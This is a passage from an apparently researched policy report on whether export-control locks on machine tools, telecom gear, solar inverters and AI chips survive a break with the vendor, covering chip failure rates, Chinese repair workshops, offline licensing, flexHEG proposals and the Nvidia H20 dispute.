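Unlocking can be delayed even when the maker is in business. Boing Boing's *High-end CNC machines can't be moved without manufacturers' permission* (2014) relayed a complaint from the owner of a Mori Seiki milling machine who needed an unlock code after any move, and getting the code could reportedly take a month. A commenter replied that a bad service contractor had caused the delay and that a representative of the maker had quickly offered to fix it. The complaint is weak evidence of how long a reset normally takes, but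 the remedy in this dispute was to call the maker, and an owner loses that option when the relationship breaks down.

Owners seem to move machines without permission. In October 2021, JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI not to treat an unauthorised move as a breach of the buyer's promises if the detector had stopped the machine. The exporter would prove this with photographs of the machine, the detector's status and the serial number. The request suggests that detectors do sometimes stop machines, but it doesn't establish how often.

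### Russian factories and missing lathes

There is no well-documented public case of a relocation detector stopping a machine in Russia or China. Successful locks might go unnoticed, because a smuggler has little reason to report a locked machine. But many foreign machine tools are working in Russian arms factories.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency, GUR, keeps a public database of foreign machine tools used in Russian arms production. It listed 1,104 machines when GUR's *Ukraine launches portal "Tools of war in the weapon of the aggressor"* (2024) announced it. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war* (2026) reports that it listed 1,635 machines at 218 plants by 29 April 2026. Some of the increase may reflect more research.

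The machines' arrival dates matter more than their total number. The Ukrainian research group StateWatch reported in *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025) that about 80% of the 1,400 Western machines identified by then (about 1,120) had probably reached Russia before the full-scale invasion. If those machines are still where their makers installed them, a relocation detector would not have been triggered. In that case, the customer became an enemy without moving the machine, as would happen if a government nationalised a data centre full of AI chips.

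Lathes made by Tsugami, another Japanese company, are a clearer case of diversion. In *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms*, Prots (2025) reported that more than 300 of them had gone missing after Tsugami sold them to seven Chinese companies. Investigators had traced about 30 to Russia. Because nobody could disable the machines remotely, Japan ordered Tsugami to stop dealing with the companies involved and stop supporting machines in Russia. These details come from Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, who was describing a Japanese investigation's findings.

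Customs data suggest that the 30 are only a small part of the trade. The Insider's *Yen don't stink* found that shipments of Tsugami machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, mostly through China. Only four of the 206 shipments in 2024 contained used goods, so Russian buyers were mainly getting new machines rather than ones taken out of other factories.

Japan's export conditions may not cover many of these lathes, because Tsugami also has a factory in China. For StateWatch's *"Lost" Machines* (2025), journalists posed as Russian buyers and contacted a Chinese dealer. The dealer eventually said it couldn't supply Japanese-made machines but offered any model from Tsugami's Chinese subsidiary. An American rule about locks on AI chips could have a similar gap if it covered only exports from the United States while companies made equivalent chips elsewhere.

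A lock that depends on the maker's staff can fail if they are disloyal. DMG MORI said an internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-made machines without permission. It identified three buyers, all civilian. DMG MORI had shut down its factory in Ulyanovsk to keep its technology from the Russian government, but lost control of the site in February 2024. According to ZN.UA's *Machine Tools for Iskanders* (2026), a Ukrainian investigation, the factory has resumed work for the Russian arms industry and exhibited copies of two Western models in May 2026.

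The evidence from China is less direct. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in 2023 that products from DMG MORI and two other companies might have reached a research site in China's nuclear programme, according to Table.Media's *German machines in China's nuclear program* (2023). Nikkei had analysed more than 900 bidding and contract documents, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China's nuclear program*. Such documents can show that a laboratory bought a machine, but not whether it had a detector or worked on arrival.

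Ukrainian officials don't think the existing locks are enough. In 2024, GUR wanted governments to make manufacturers install GPS trackers and remote controls, and it was still calling for continuous location tracking in January 2026, according to ArmyInform's *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools* (2026). It also warned that Russian arms companies often lease foreign machines, which can hide who uses them. Location tracking alone wouldn't reveal the actual user.

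### Russian mobile networks after Nokia and Ericsson

In April 2022, Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson announced that they were pulling out of Russia. They and China's Huawei and ZTE had supplied most of the country's wireless network equipment. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Failing Technology Museum* (2022) expected serious problems because the networks relied almost entirely on foreign companies for maintenance and upgrades.

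Nokia and Ericsson left Russia gradually, partly because Western governments didn't want the networks to fail. *Nokia and Ericsson quit Russia* (Forrester, 2022) quotes Nokia as saying that those governments worried that Russians would lose access to outside information. Nokia therefore planned to help maintain the networks while it withdrew, and applied for a licence to do so, according to ITPro's *Nokia exits Russian market*. In September, Ericsson was still giving Russian clients software and technical support but said it had sold no equipment to mobile operators there since the war began, according to RTÉ's *Ericsson says no hardware exported to Russia*.

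Software updates were due to end next. *Russian mobile calls, internet seen deteriorating after Nokia, Ericsson leave*, published by Dunya News in late 2022, cited industry sources who considered the loss of updates and patches the biggest obstacle to keeping the networks running. Operators could stockpile hardware but not fixes for flaws that nobody had found yet. The same sources said Huawei, which had more than a third of the market, had stopped selling new equipment in Russia but still provided updates and maintenance.

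The operators stockpiled equipment after the invasion, buying tens of millions of dollars' worth from Nokia, Ericsson and the American company Cisco, according to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP). DGAP expected these reserves to run out by the end of 2024. The vendors eventually destroyed the stock left in their warehouses.

Russia's mobile networks did not suddenly collapse and were still operating in 2025, though the forecasts of deterioration may have been partly right. By then, the most noticeable interruptions were shutdowns that the authorities ordered to defend against drones, which makes it hard for outsiders to detect a gradual decline caused by missing parts or updates.

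A sanctioned owner of AI chips might do worse than the Russian operators, who had months to prepare, vendors that helped during the withdrawal, and a large Chinese supplier that kept servicing its own equipment. The case shows that infrastructure can keep running after vendors withdraw gradually, if no lock disables it. It is much weaker evidence about an abrupt cut-off by governments that want the equipment to stop working.

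### Solar inverters and a quarrel between companies

Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, makes inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. Sol-Ark sells them in the United States under its own name and has exclusive rights there, but other sellers imported Deye's inverters anyway. In November 2024, some of these imported units displayed a message telling owners to contact their dealer, and stopped working.

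The companies disagree about what happened. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the United States, and that it hadn't remotely controlled or affected them. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions, according to *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024) on the German technology blog BornCity. The blog also reported cases in the UK and Pakistan, which contradicts Deye's account.

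EG4 Electronics (2024), a competing supplier with an obvious commercial interest in the story, issued a joint statement with its partner Luxpowertek describing "unauthorized disabling" of homeowners' inverters. They also said that the messages referred to exclusivity agreements. According to the volunteer-run Rossmann Group wiki, Deye deliberately disabled connected units that it thought had entered the country unofficially. No independent count of the affected inverters is available, and it is unclear how long they stayed off.

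Many owners probably did not know about the dispute. In the thread *Sol-ark counterfeit inverters bricking*, an installer, solarken, had heard that some owners bought their inverters from ordinary distributors and that their systems then stopped. Another user corrected the word "counterfeit", explaining that the inverters were genuine Deye products imported through unofficial channels. Sol-Ark offered affected owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year, so owners who accepted would have had to pay a second time.

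BornCity reported that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, whether an inverter was locked depended on whether it was online, not on who was to blame for importing it. Owners who had followed the normal advice to connect their equipment for monitoring and updates were worse off than those who hadn't. Buyers of AI chips could respond by avoiding connections too. A small cloud company that bought its chips through a reseller can't easily check every earlier sale, so a few wrongful shutdowns would give it a good reason to keep its chips offline.

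### Online locks and locks that act alone

The online locks in Melitopol and the inverter dispute both apparently took effect while the vendor's side could still reach the machines, so whoever controlled the locks could choose which machines to target. That choice looks justified in Melitopol and unfair in the inverter dispute, but the people using the machines had no say in either case. Once contact ends, whoever controls the lock can no longer choose targets, and the same would apply to ASML's reported ability to disable its EUV machines.

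A relocation detector locks the machine without any decision by the vendor, but the vendor still has considerable control over when it restarts. The two designs therefore behave in almost opposite ways after the vendor relationship breaks down.

| Event | Online lock | Relocation detector |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sends a mistaken command before the break | The machine stops, and may stay stopped if the break comes before a correction | No effect |
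| The holder keeps the machine in place after the break | It keeps working | It keeps working |
| The holder moves the machine after the break | It keeps working | It stops, with nobody to reset it |

Neither lock stops a hostile holder who doesn't move the machine after contact ends. Offline licensing for AI chips would stop such a holder, because the allowance runs out wherever the chip is.

Supplies seem to have mattered more than locks for the machine tools and telecom equipment in Russia, mainly because no lock is known to have stopped them. Japan reportedly responded to the missing Tsugami lathes by ending support, since it couldn't switch them off. B4Ukraine's *Block Western CNCs, then Russia's arsenal fails* calls for both GPS trackers on new machines and an end to servicing and software updates for any machine in Russia. JMTBA also warns that a customer who breaks the export promises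 on one machine may lose service on its others. That is a serious threat to a manufacturer with a dozen Japanese machines, but not to a Russian arms factory whose suppliers have already left.

Russia is trying to replace the missing support. Documents obtained by ZN.UA show that companies in the arms group Almaz-Antey are developing spare parts for Western machine tools in Russian military factories, and plan to replace the tools' electronic control systems with Russian ones. The investigation doesn't establish how well the replacements work. Russian customers still seem to prefer controls from the Japanese company Fanuc, partly because more of their workers know how to use them. The Fanuc controls reach these customers inside Chinese machines.

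## How long does an AI chip stay useful without its maker?

A control on an AI chip has to work only while the chip is worth using. A chip is worth using for about four years after its release to train the largest models, and probably for six to eight years for other AI work. Most chips would physically last that long without their vendor, especially if independent workshops could repair them. Licences and grace periods are mostly far shorter, so a lock would have to withstand attack for years after the last licence expired.

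### Most failures don't destroy the chip

Large clusters break down often, but a restart fixes many of the faults. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, covers 504 Nvidia B200 chips that trained a language model in late 2025. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, ten of them GPU errors. At that rate, 100 chips would have about 13 GPU errors a year. The standard remedy for each of the ten errors was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server.

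Faults also tend to come from a few bad machines. Three of the cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators kept a server out of a job, although some of those decisions were precautionary. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found a more extreme pattern in 848 older Nvidia chips at the University of Illinois. The chips logged more than 63,000 errors over 855 days, but a single chip produced 99% of the most common kind. One type of serious memory fault affected six chips and another affected four, and operators probably replaced those chips. The 848 chips were busy only about half the time, so chips that train models around the clock might wear out faster.

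The most widely quoted failure rate, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. The run used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. In 54 days, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and their memory caused another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics. Scaled up to a year, that gives:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%

The 9% figure counts interruptions, although an AFP article carried by SpaceDaily called it an annual failure rate, which suggests that 9% of the chips died. TweakTown reports that only three of the interruptions needed significant manual work, so the share of chips that Meta permanently lost was probably much lower. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives a higher rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, or about 18% a year. That matches the rate from counting all 419 unexpected interruptions in Meta's run, including those caused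 by network faults.

Other operators have depended more on their vendors. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair time in a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced AI chips was limited mainly by the outside servicing schedule. After a break with the vendor, machines that needed such repairs would stay out of use until someone else learned to fix them.

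### Ten thousand chips with no replacements

Suppose a holder has 10,000 chips when contact with the vendor ends, can't buy any more, and loses a fixed share of the remainder each year:

chips left = 10,000 × (1 − annual loss) ^ years

If 9% of the chips were lost each year, about 7,500 would remain after three years, 6,200 after five, and half the original number after seven.

A workshop with no new parts could still repair chips by cannibalising dead boards. If it could build one working chip out of every two that failed, the annual loss would fall from 9% to 4.5%. The table also includes a much higher failure rate of 25%, because repairers in China told Reuters that Nvidia GPUs generally last two to five years before they need repair. Repairers mostly see chips that have broken, so they may underestimate how long the rest last.

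| Chips that fail each year | Share of failures repaired | Left after three years | Left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | None | 7,500 | 6,200 |
| 9% | Half | 8,700 | 7,900 |
| 9% | Four in five | 9,500 | 9,100 |
| 25% | None | 4,200 | 2,400 |
| 25% | Four in five | 8,600 | 7,700 |

With good repair, even the harsh case leaves more working chips than the 9% case does without repair. The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but real chips may fail more often as they age. A repaired chip may also fail again sooner than one that never broke.

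The holder couldn't use every surviving chip for one large training run, because it would need some as spares. Cui and colleagues projected that operators would need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures. If a holder with 7,500 working chips kept 5–20% in reserve, it would have roughly 6,000 to 7,100 for the run.

Evidence from an older supercomputer suggests that 9% is a fairly pessimistic assumption when cooling is good. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* discusses a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% in the coolest positions and above 60% in the warmest. These figures imply losses of 2% to 8% a year. The comparison is loose because Titan's GPUs used less power than current AI chips and most of their work wasn't AI.

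Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous Google employee, quoted by an anonymous investor. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which came out in 2020.

### China's independent repair trade

Chinese workshops already repair Nvidia chips without the company's help. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen small companies offering the service, mainly for H100s and A100s. The United States had banned sales of both models to China in 2022. One company said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a testing room that could hold 256 servers. Another said it could repair up to 200 a month.

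The first company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, and the second charged about 10% of the chip's original price. They tested software, repaired fans, diagnosed faults in circuit boards and memory, and replaced broken parts. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) also found Chinese repairers salvaging components from dead boards of banned GPUs.

In the 10,000-chip example, a 9% failure rate means 75 broken chips a month in the first year. Either company could repair that many. At the first company's highest price, a year's repairs would cost about $2.5 million, which is trivial for a state and affordable for most owners of 10,000 AI chips.

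Nvidia can't legally repair or replace restricted products in China. A spokesperson told Reuters that using them without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." The repair trade is good evidence against the technical claim, since customers wouldn't pay to repair chips they couldn't use. The economic claim is more plausible for a company that could buy supported chips instead, which many of these customers couldn't do.

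Reuters relied on anonymous repairers who had some reason to exaggerate their capacity, and it didn't report what share of repairs succeed. Workshops also can't make Nvidia processors, so when one is beyond repair, they need another from a broken board or a smuggler.

None of these chips had a mandatory governance lock. Nvidia fuses the secret behind the device key into the silicon of its recent chips, so a processor moved to a salvaged board would presumably keep its identity. A lock built into the silicon would also move with the processor, so repairing the board wouldn't remove the lock.

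### Software without a support contract

A chip's holder can run most AI software without a support contract. Nvidia has long let anyone download its ordinary data-centre drivers, CUDA, and the main libraries that AI programs use with CUDA. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, is open source. Nvidia charges for its virtual GPU software and for AI Enterprise, a package of supported programs. A sanctioned holder may have no legal right to download even the free software, but copies are easy to obtain and keep working.

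Even with spare parts, the holder would need people who could maintain the software. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, software faults accounted for 46% of maintenance tickets and hardware faults for 41%, according to *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026).

A break with the vendor would probably do more damage soon after a chip's release. Lablup describes persistent compatibility problems when its B200 chips were new, partly because a widely used programming tool didn't yet support the latest CUDA. An owner cut off then might be stuck with a chip that worked badly, whereas the A100 has had six years of fixes. Analysts at Alpine Macro pointed out in Fortune (2025) that later software can also make an old chip faster, and an owner without updates would miss those gains.

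Even a vendor that stays in business eventually stops updating old chips. CUDA 13, released in August 2025, dropped support for Nvidia's V100, which came out in 2017. V100 owners can keep using the previous version, but they are now in much the same position as owners whose vendor has left.

### When does a working chip become obsolete?

Titan's owners retired it because a newer machine did more work for the same electricity, although Titan could have kept running. AI chips may also become obsolete before they wear out, and they become obsolete sooner for training the largest models than for other work.

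The research group Epoch AI measured the time between a chip's release and the publication of the last "frontier" model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. For the five chip designs it could assess from the V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Because this period starts at the chip's release, a chip bought two years later would have only about two years of frontier training left.

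In late 2025, experts disagreed sharply about how long chips stay useful for less demanding work. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University argued in CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) that better chips arrived so often that older ones would soon cost more to run than they earned. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by 17 December. An analyst quoted by AFP said chips lost 85–90% of their market value within three to four years.

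Rents then rose. One-year H100 contracts went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), and some customers renewed theirs through 2028. By November the H100 price was about $3.11, up nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026). The cloud company CoreWeave said its prices for A100s and H100s had risen by 30–50% in one quarter.

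Higher rents don't prove that old chips will stay valuable. Sing Tao Daily noted that the H100 price was still below its September 2024 level, and that some of the increase might reflect tighter credit, which forces companies to rent chips they would rather buy. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Age eventually lowers the price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median advertised price rose from $1.35 to $1.60 for models released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for the oldest group, which customers could still rent.

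The cost of electricity alone wouldn't make an H100 uneconomic for a long time. The chip uses about 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling that to cover cooling and the rest of the server gives 14 cents, less than 5% of the November rent. Kshirsagar's argument works better for a data centre with no spare power capacity, because each old chip there uses electricity that a newer one could use more productively.

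A sanctioned holder, or an army with captured chips, may be unable to get newer ones, so it would probably keep using the chips it has for as long as they work, even if a large cloud company would have scrapped them.

### Comparing chip life with control life

The next table compares controls and records described earlier with a chip that is useful for six years.

| Control or record | How long it lasts without the vendor or regulator | Share of six years |
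|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sample answer that a certificate is good | 24 hours | 0.05% |
| One sample offline licence | 6.8 days of continuous use | 0.3% |
| Nvidia's default grace period for virtual GPUs | 7 days | 0.3% |
| Ten stored offline licences | 68 days of continuous use | 3% |
| Licence file on a local Nvidia server | Up to 3 years | Up to 50% |
| Signature check and rollback protection | No expiry | 100% |
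| Certificates identifying an Nvidia chip | Until the year 9999 | 100% |

A short licence is useful to a regulator only if the lock keeps working after the licence runs out. Suppose an army seizes chips one year after their release, and an offline licensing lock stops them from working within a week. Going by Epoch AI's median, the chips would have 2.9 years of use in frontier training left. If a state laboratory took a year to defeat the lock, the army would lose about a third of that time, but only a fifth of the chips' five remaining years of general use. To deny the army all five years, the lock would have to hold that long against people who could practise on thousands of seized chips.

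A delay matters most when the chips are new. A lock that held for three years would keep these chips out of frontier training almost entirely. The army would then have older chips with two years of general use left, or more if it had nothing better.

The same calculation applies to an honest holder. If a vendor went bankrupt a year after a chip's release and nobody else could issue licences, a university would lose nearly five years' use of a working chip when its one-week licence expired.

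An offline licensing lock could also run out of eFuses for recording licences before the chip wore out. With 100 eFuses, each licence would have to last at least 29 days for the chip to run continuously for eight years.

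## Can a control be built to survive the break, and at whose cost?

Designers can make a control outlast the vendor, but mostly by making the chip depend on someone else, such as a regulator, a group of governments or an independent server operator. If that party fails, the controls best able to keep an army from using captured chips would also stop lawful users' chips from working. Suspicion of such controls has already caused trouble between Nvidia and China.

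### Off-switches spread across the chip

Offline licensing, which halts a chip when its signed allowance runs out, would use firmware and security hardware that chips already have. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed a stronger version built into the silicon. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a small but essential operation, such as routing data. A block would work in four steps:

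1. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner, to a licensing authority.
2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its own circuit and adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that the blocks may have to be bigger once designers add the usual protective circuits.

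The chip needs nothing from its vendor to accept a licence, so the lock would survive a bankruptcy. But the public key is part of the circuit, so nobody can replace it. With Petrie's earlier firmware design, a vendor could release an update that made the chips accept licences from a different regulator. With this design, the chips would stop working permanently if the authority lost every copy of its private key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage if one is stolen.

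Besides keeping the key safe, someone has to run a large service for as long as the chips are in use. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day. The authority would then have to sign two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Holders couldn't save licences for use after a restart, because a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power and the next licence has to match a new random number. For network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, and emergency delivery by satellite or courier.

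### Rules that several governments can change

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put the rules in a separate processor next to the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which credits the original concept to the researcher David Dalrymple, combines this "guarantee processor" with a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could enforce rules and prove claims about how someone had used the chip, such as how much computation went into training a model.

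Authorised parties could change the rules through firmware updates. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor could accept only updates that the appropriate stakeholders had approved. Under an international agreement, those stakeholders might be all or most of a group of governments.

After a break, the processor could keep enforcing the last rules it received, and no outsider would need to read a report or send an inspector. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), suggested that local checks would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

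But fixed rules become outdated. Ansari points out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. A limit on training runs would therefore restrict less each year unless the signatories lowered it. A related idea is to require several parties to approve a training run. Nobody has built a prototype of this, and Ansari lists what to do about an unresponsive signatory as an open question.

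The enclosure also depends on power, which it needs to detect tampering even when the chip is unplugged, so the memo proposes batteries and a power supply during shipment. One option it lists is a fail-safe that permanently disables the device if power is lost. A chip with this fail-safe could become permanently unusable in a bankrupt company's warehouse when its battery ran out.

Repair would also be harder. Independent workshops in China keep Nvidia chips working by opening them up and replacing parts, which might trigger a tamper-proof enclosure's defenses against attack. If the vendor had closed, an honest holder could lose a chip to a fault that a workshop could otherwise have fixed.

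FlexHEGs are at an early stage. *Can hardware save us from software* reports that projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and that developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. It adds that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active when the paper was written.

### Regulators and independent operators

Moving the power to issue licences from the vendor to a regulator protects holders from the vendor's bankruptcy, but not from the regulator's failures. O'Gara and colleagues prefer government oversight partly because companies face commercial pressure. But a regulator faces political pressure, and it can lose its budget or legal authority.

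Offline licensing can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In RAND's version, described by Ansari, a chip without a licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand such chips would do about as much work as 100 normal ones. That is useless for training a large model, but a university could probably still retrieve its files and test the hardware.

Having a certified third party run the control, as CSET proposed for location checks, is the cheapest arrangement to preserve. Ansari cites an IAPS estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. A government or an industry fund could easily pay to keep it running after a vendor closed, as long as the operator already had a copy of the device-key record.

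| Proposal | What survives if the vendor closes | Who has to keep working | What happens if they stop too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switches | The whole lock | The licensing authority | The chip halts when its allowance runs out or it loses power |
| FlexHEG with fixed rules | Enforcement of the last rules | Nobody until the rules need changing, if the enclosure has power | The old rules stay in force |
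| FlexHEG with expiring licences | The lock and the last rules | Enough of the governments that sign | The chip halts |
| Offline licences from a regulator | The lock, but no firmware fixes | The regulator | The chip halts or slows to 1% |
| Third-party verification servers | Location checks, and attestation of old firmware | The operator | The chip keeps running unobserved |

### Why a seized chip is the hardest case

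CNAS distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, the holder has little reason to attack the control. In a covertly adversarial setting, the holder wants to defeat it without getting caught, and in an openly adversarial one, the holder wants to defeat it and doesn't care about getting caught.

A university whose vendor has gone bankrupt belongs in the first group, a reseller that wants to keep buying chips while secretly diverting some in the second, and an army that has captured a data centre in the third.

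The difference matters because much of the proposed security relies on the fear of getting caught. CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to alter them leaves a permanent mark, and thinks this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Ansari recommends the same standard for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspections. But an army with captured chips won't admit inspectors and has no reason to hide its tampering, so the mark wouldn't deter it. The chip would have to withstand the attack itself, and the vendor could no longer strengthen it.

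Petrie's off-switches are meant to be strong enough to survive such a break, although a state openly trying to unlock chips is only the design's "ambitious" threat model. The main threat model is a secret project outside government, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. If the project spent its whole budget unlocking exactly 10,000, it would spend $100,000 per chip, more than twice what the chips sent to Russia reportedly cost.

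Ansari thinks that working on thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a state. That is probably right for a state that can still buy chips or make good ones, but less convincing for one that can do neither.

None of this protection will be available soon. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to build adequately secure hardware. Its full report, as cited by Ansari, adds four years for chips with that hardware to become sufficiently widespread. Even if the firms had started at once, the chips would not be widespread enough until some time between mid-2029 and early 2032. The firmware version of offline licensing could arrive much sooner, but it would offer weaker protection.

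### When a control stops the wrong chips

A fail-closed control will stop a lawful user's chips if anything prevents the next licence from arriving. The simplest cause is an outage. After a power cut, a data centre with 10,000 chips of Petrie's design and 1,000 blocks per chip would need ten million licences before all the chips could work again. The authority in the earlier calculation could sign that many in only about seven minutes. But if a storm had cut both the power and the data centre's internet connection, the chips would stay off even after the power came back.

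A vendor's bankruptcy is most dangerous if the vendor also issues the licences, which CNAS's proposal allows. A liquidator would then control the signing key and have a duty to raise money for creditors. The liquidator might sell the key to a company that charged holders for every renewal, or might find nobody willing to pay to run the service.

In a political dispute, the licensing authority could be working perfectly and still refuse to renew licences. A government could withhold them from an entire country during a trade dispute, including from hospitals and universities that had no part in it. Something similar apparently happened to the American homeowners whose solar inverters stopped working during a quarrel over sales rights.

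The proposed controls would probably affect fewer devices than Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* implies. The blog post, which opposes built-in controls, warns that Nvidia GPUs are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, but CNAS wants the controls mainly on data-centre AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Most scanners would be unaffected, but a hospital that used a cloud service to analyse its scans could lose that service if the provider's chips stopped working.

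Nvidia also calls a kill switch a single point of failure, and this objection is stronger. If one authority signed all the licences, an attacker who disabled that authority could stop lawful chips around the world without touching any of them.

### Long allowances, escrow, shared control and end dates

The simplest protection against these failures is a longer allowance, but it would give the same extra time to an army that captures the chip as to a lawful user. Chips with Petrie's off-switches would still stop at the first power cut, however long the allowance.

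Another option is key escrow, in which the owner of a private key deposits a copy with a third party who releases it under agreed conditions. It works best for bankruptcy, because a court can confirm that it has happened. It works less well for sanctions, because an escrow agent in the vendor's country would have to obey them too. After a nationalisation, the new government could claim to be the lawful owner and demand the key.

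Escrow has a poor reputation because of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted data but let the government decrypt it with keys held in escrow. Nvidia uses the chip as its main historical argument against built-in controls, and even CNAS (2024), which supports research into hardware controls, concedes that it had severe privacy and security vulnerabilities.

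The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper chip's escrow let officials read private data, whereas escrow for a licence lock would keep chips running. Someone who stole the licensing key could use chips without permission but couldn't read anyone's data. The vendor's firmware key is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to sign firmware that spied on the holder. Either way, escrow creates another copy of the key that could be stolen.

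Shared control reduces dependence on any one key. Suppose that five governments can sign licences. During a crisis, each has a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable, and a 2% chance of having had its key stolen. If these events are independent, the number of signatures required makes a large difference.

| Signatures required | Chance that lawful chips get no licences | Chance that thieves can issue licences |
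|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 0.001% | 10% |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.008% |
| All five | 41% | Almost zero |

Requiring signatures from three of five governments is a weaker compromise than it looks, because governments don't act independently. If all five were American allies, they might impose the same sanctions on the same day, and a sanctioned holder would be no better off than with one regulator. Including rival governments would protect holders better, but it would also make the lock harder to use against a country with allies among the signatories. The United States might then see little point in having the lock.

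Designers could also set a date after which the chip no longer needs licences. The chip would need a clock that its holder couldn't alter, which the design in the flexHEG memo already includes.

Suppose the lock ended four years after the chip's release. If an army seized the chip after one year and couldn't defeat the lock, it would have to wait three years to use it. By then the chip would probably be too old for frontier training, though it might have another two years of general use. A university that lost its supply of licences at the same time would face the same wait for the same two years of use. An end date limits an honest holder's loss but doesn't prevent it, so the university would still need a long allowance or a second licence issuer. The regulator would also give up all control over older chips, including smuggled ones.

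### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with American export restrictions. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. According to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*, an Associated Press report, the summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration lifted a block on selling the H20 to China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty.

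The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. It also pointed to calls in Congress for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Outsiders would find it difficult to rule out a backdoor that the vendor denied, but the accusation alone isn't evidence that one existed.

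The dispute began before any law required a tracking feature. The Chip Security Act was still a bill, but it had already become a reason to distrust chips that Nvidia was selling. In August, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) linked the bill to claims that American chips might already contain licence locks and usage monitoring, and asked whether the United States was overextending its power in the name of security.

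In its post, Nvidia ruled out backdoors and kill switches. It accepted diagnostic and monitoring software with customers' knowledge and consent, but described hardware controls as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". However, Nvidia largely treats built-in controls as secret backdoors, whereas CNAS proposes openly declared licences and no secret monitoring. Nvidia already sells virtual GPU software that slows down without a licence, although customers know this when they buy it. Its position on consent became less clear in November 2026, when it began requiring Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States.

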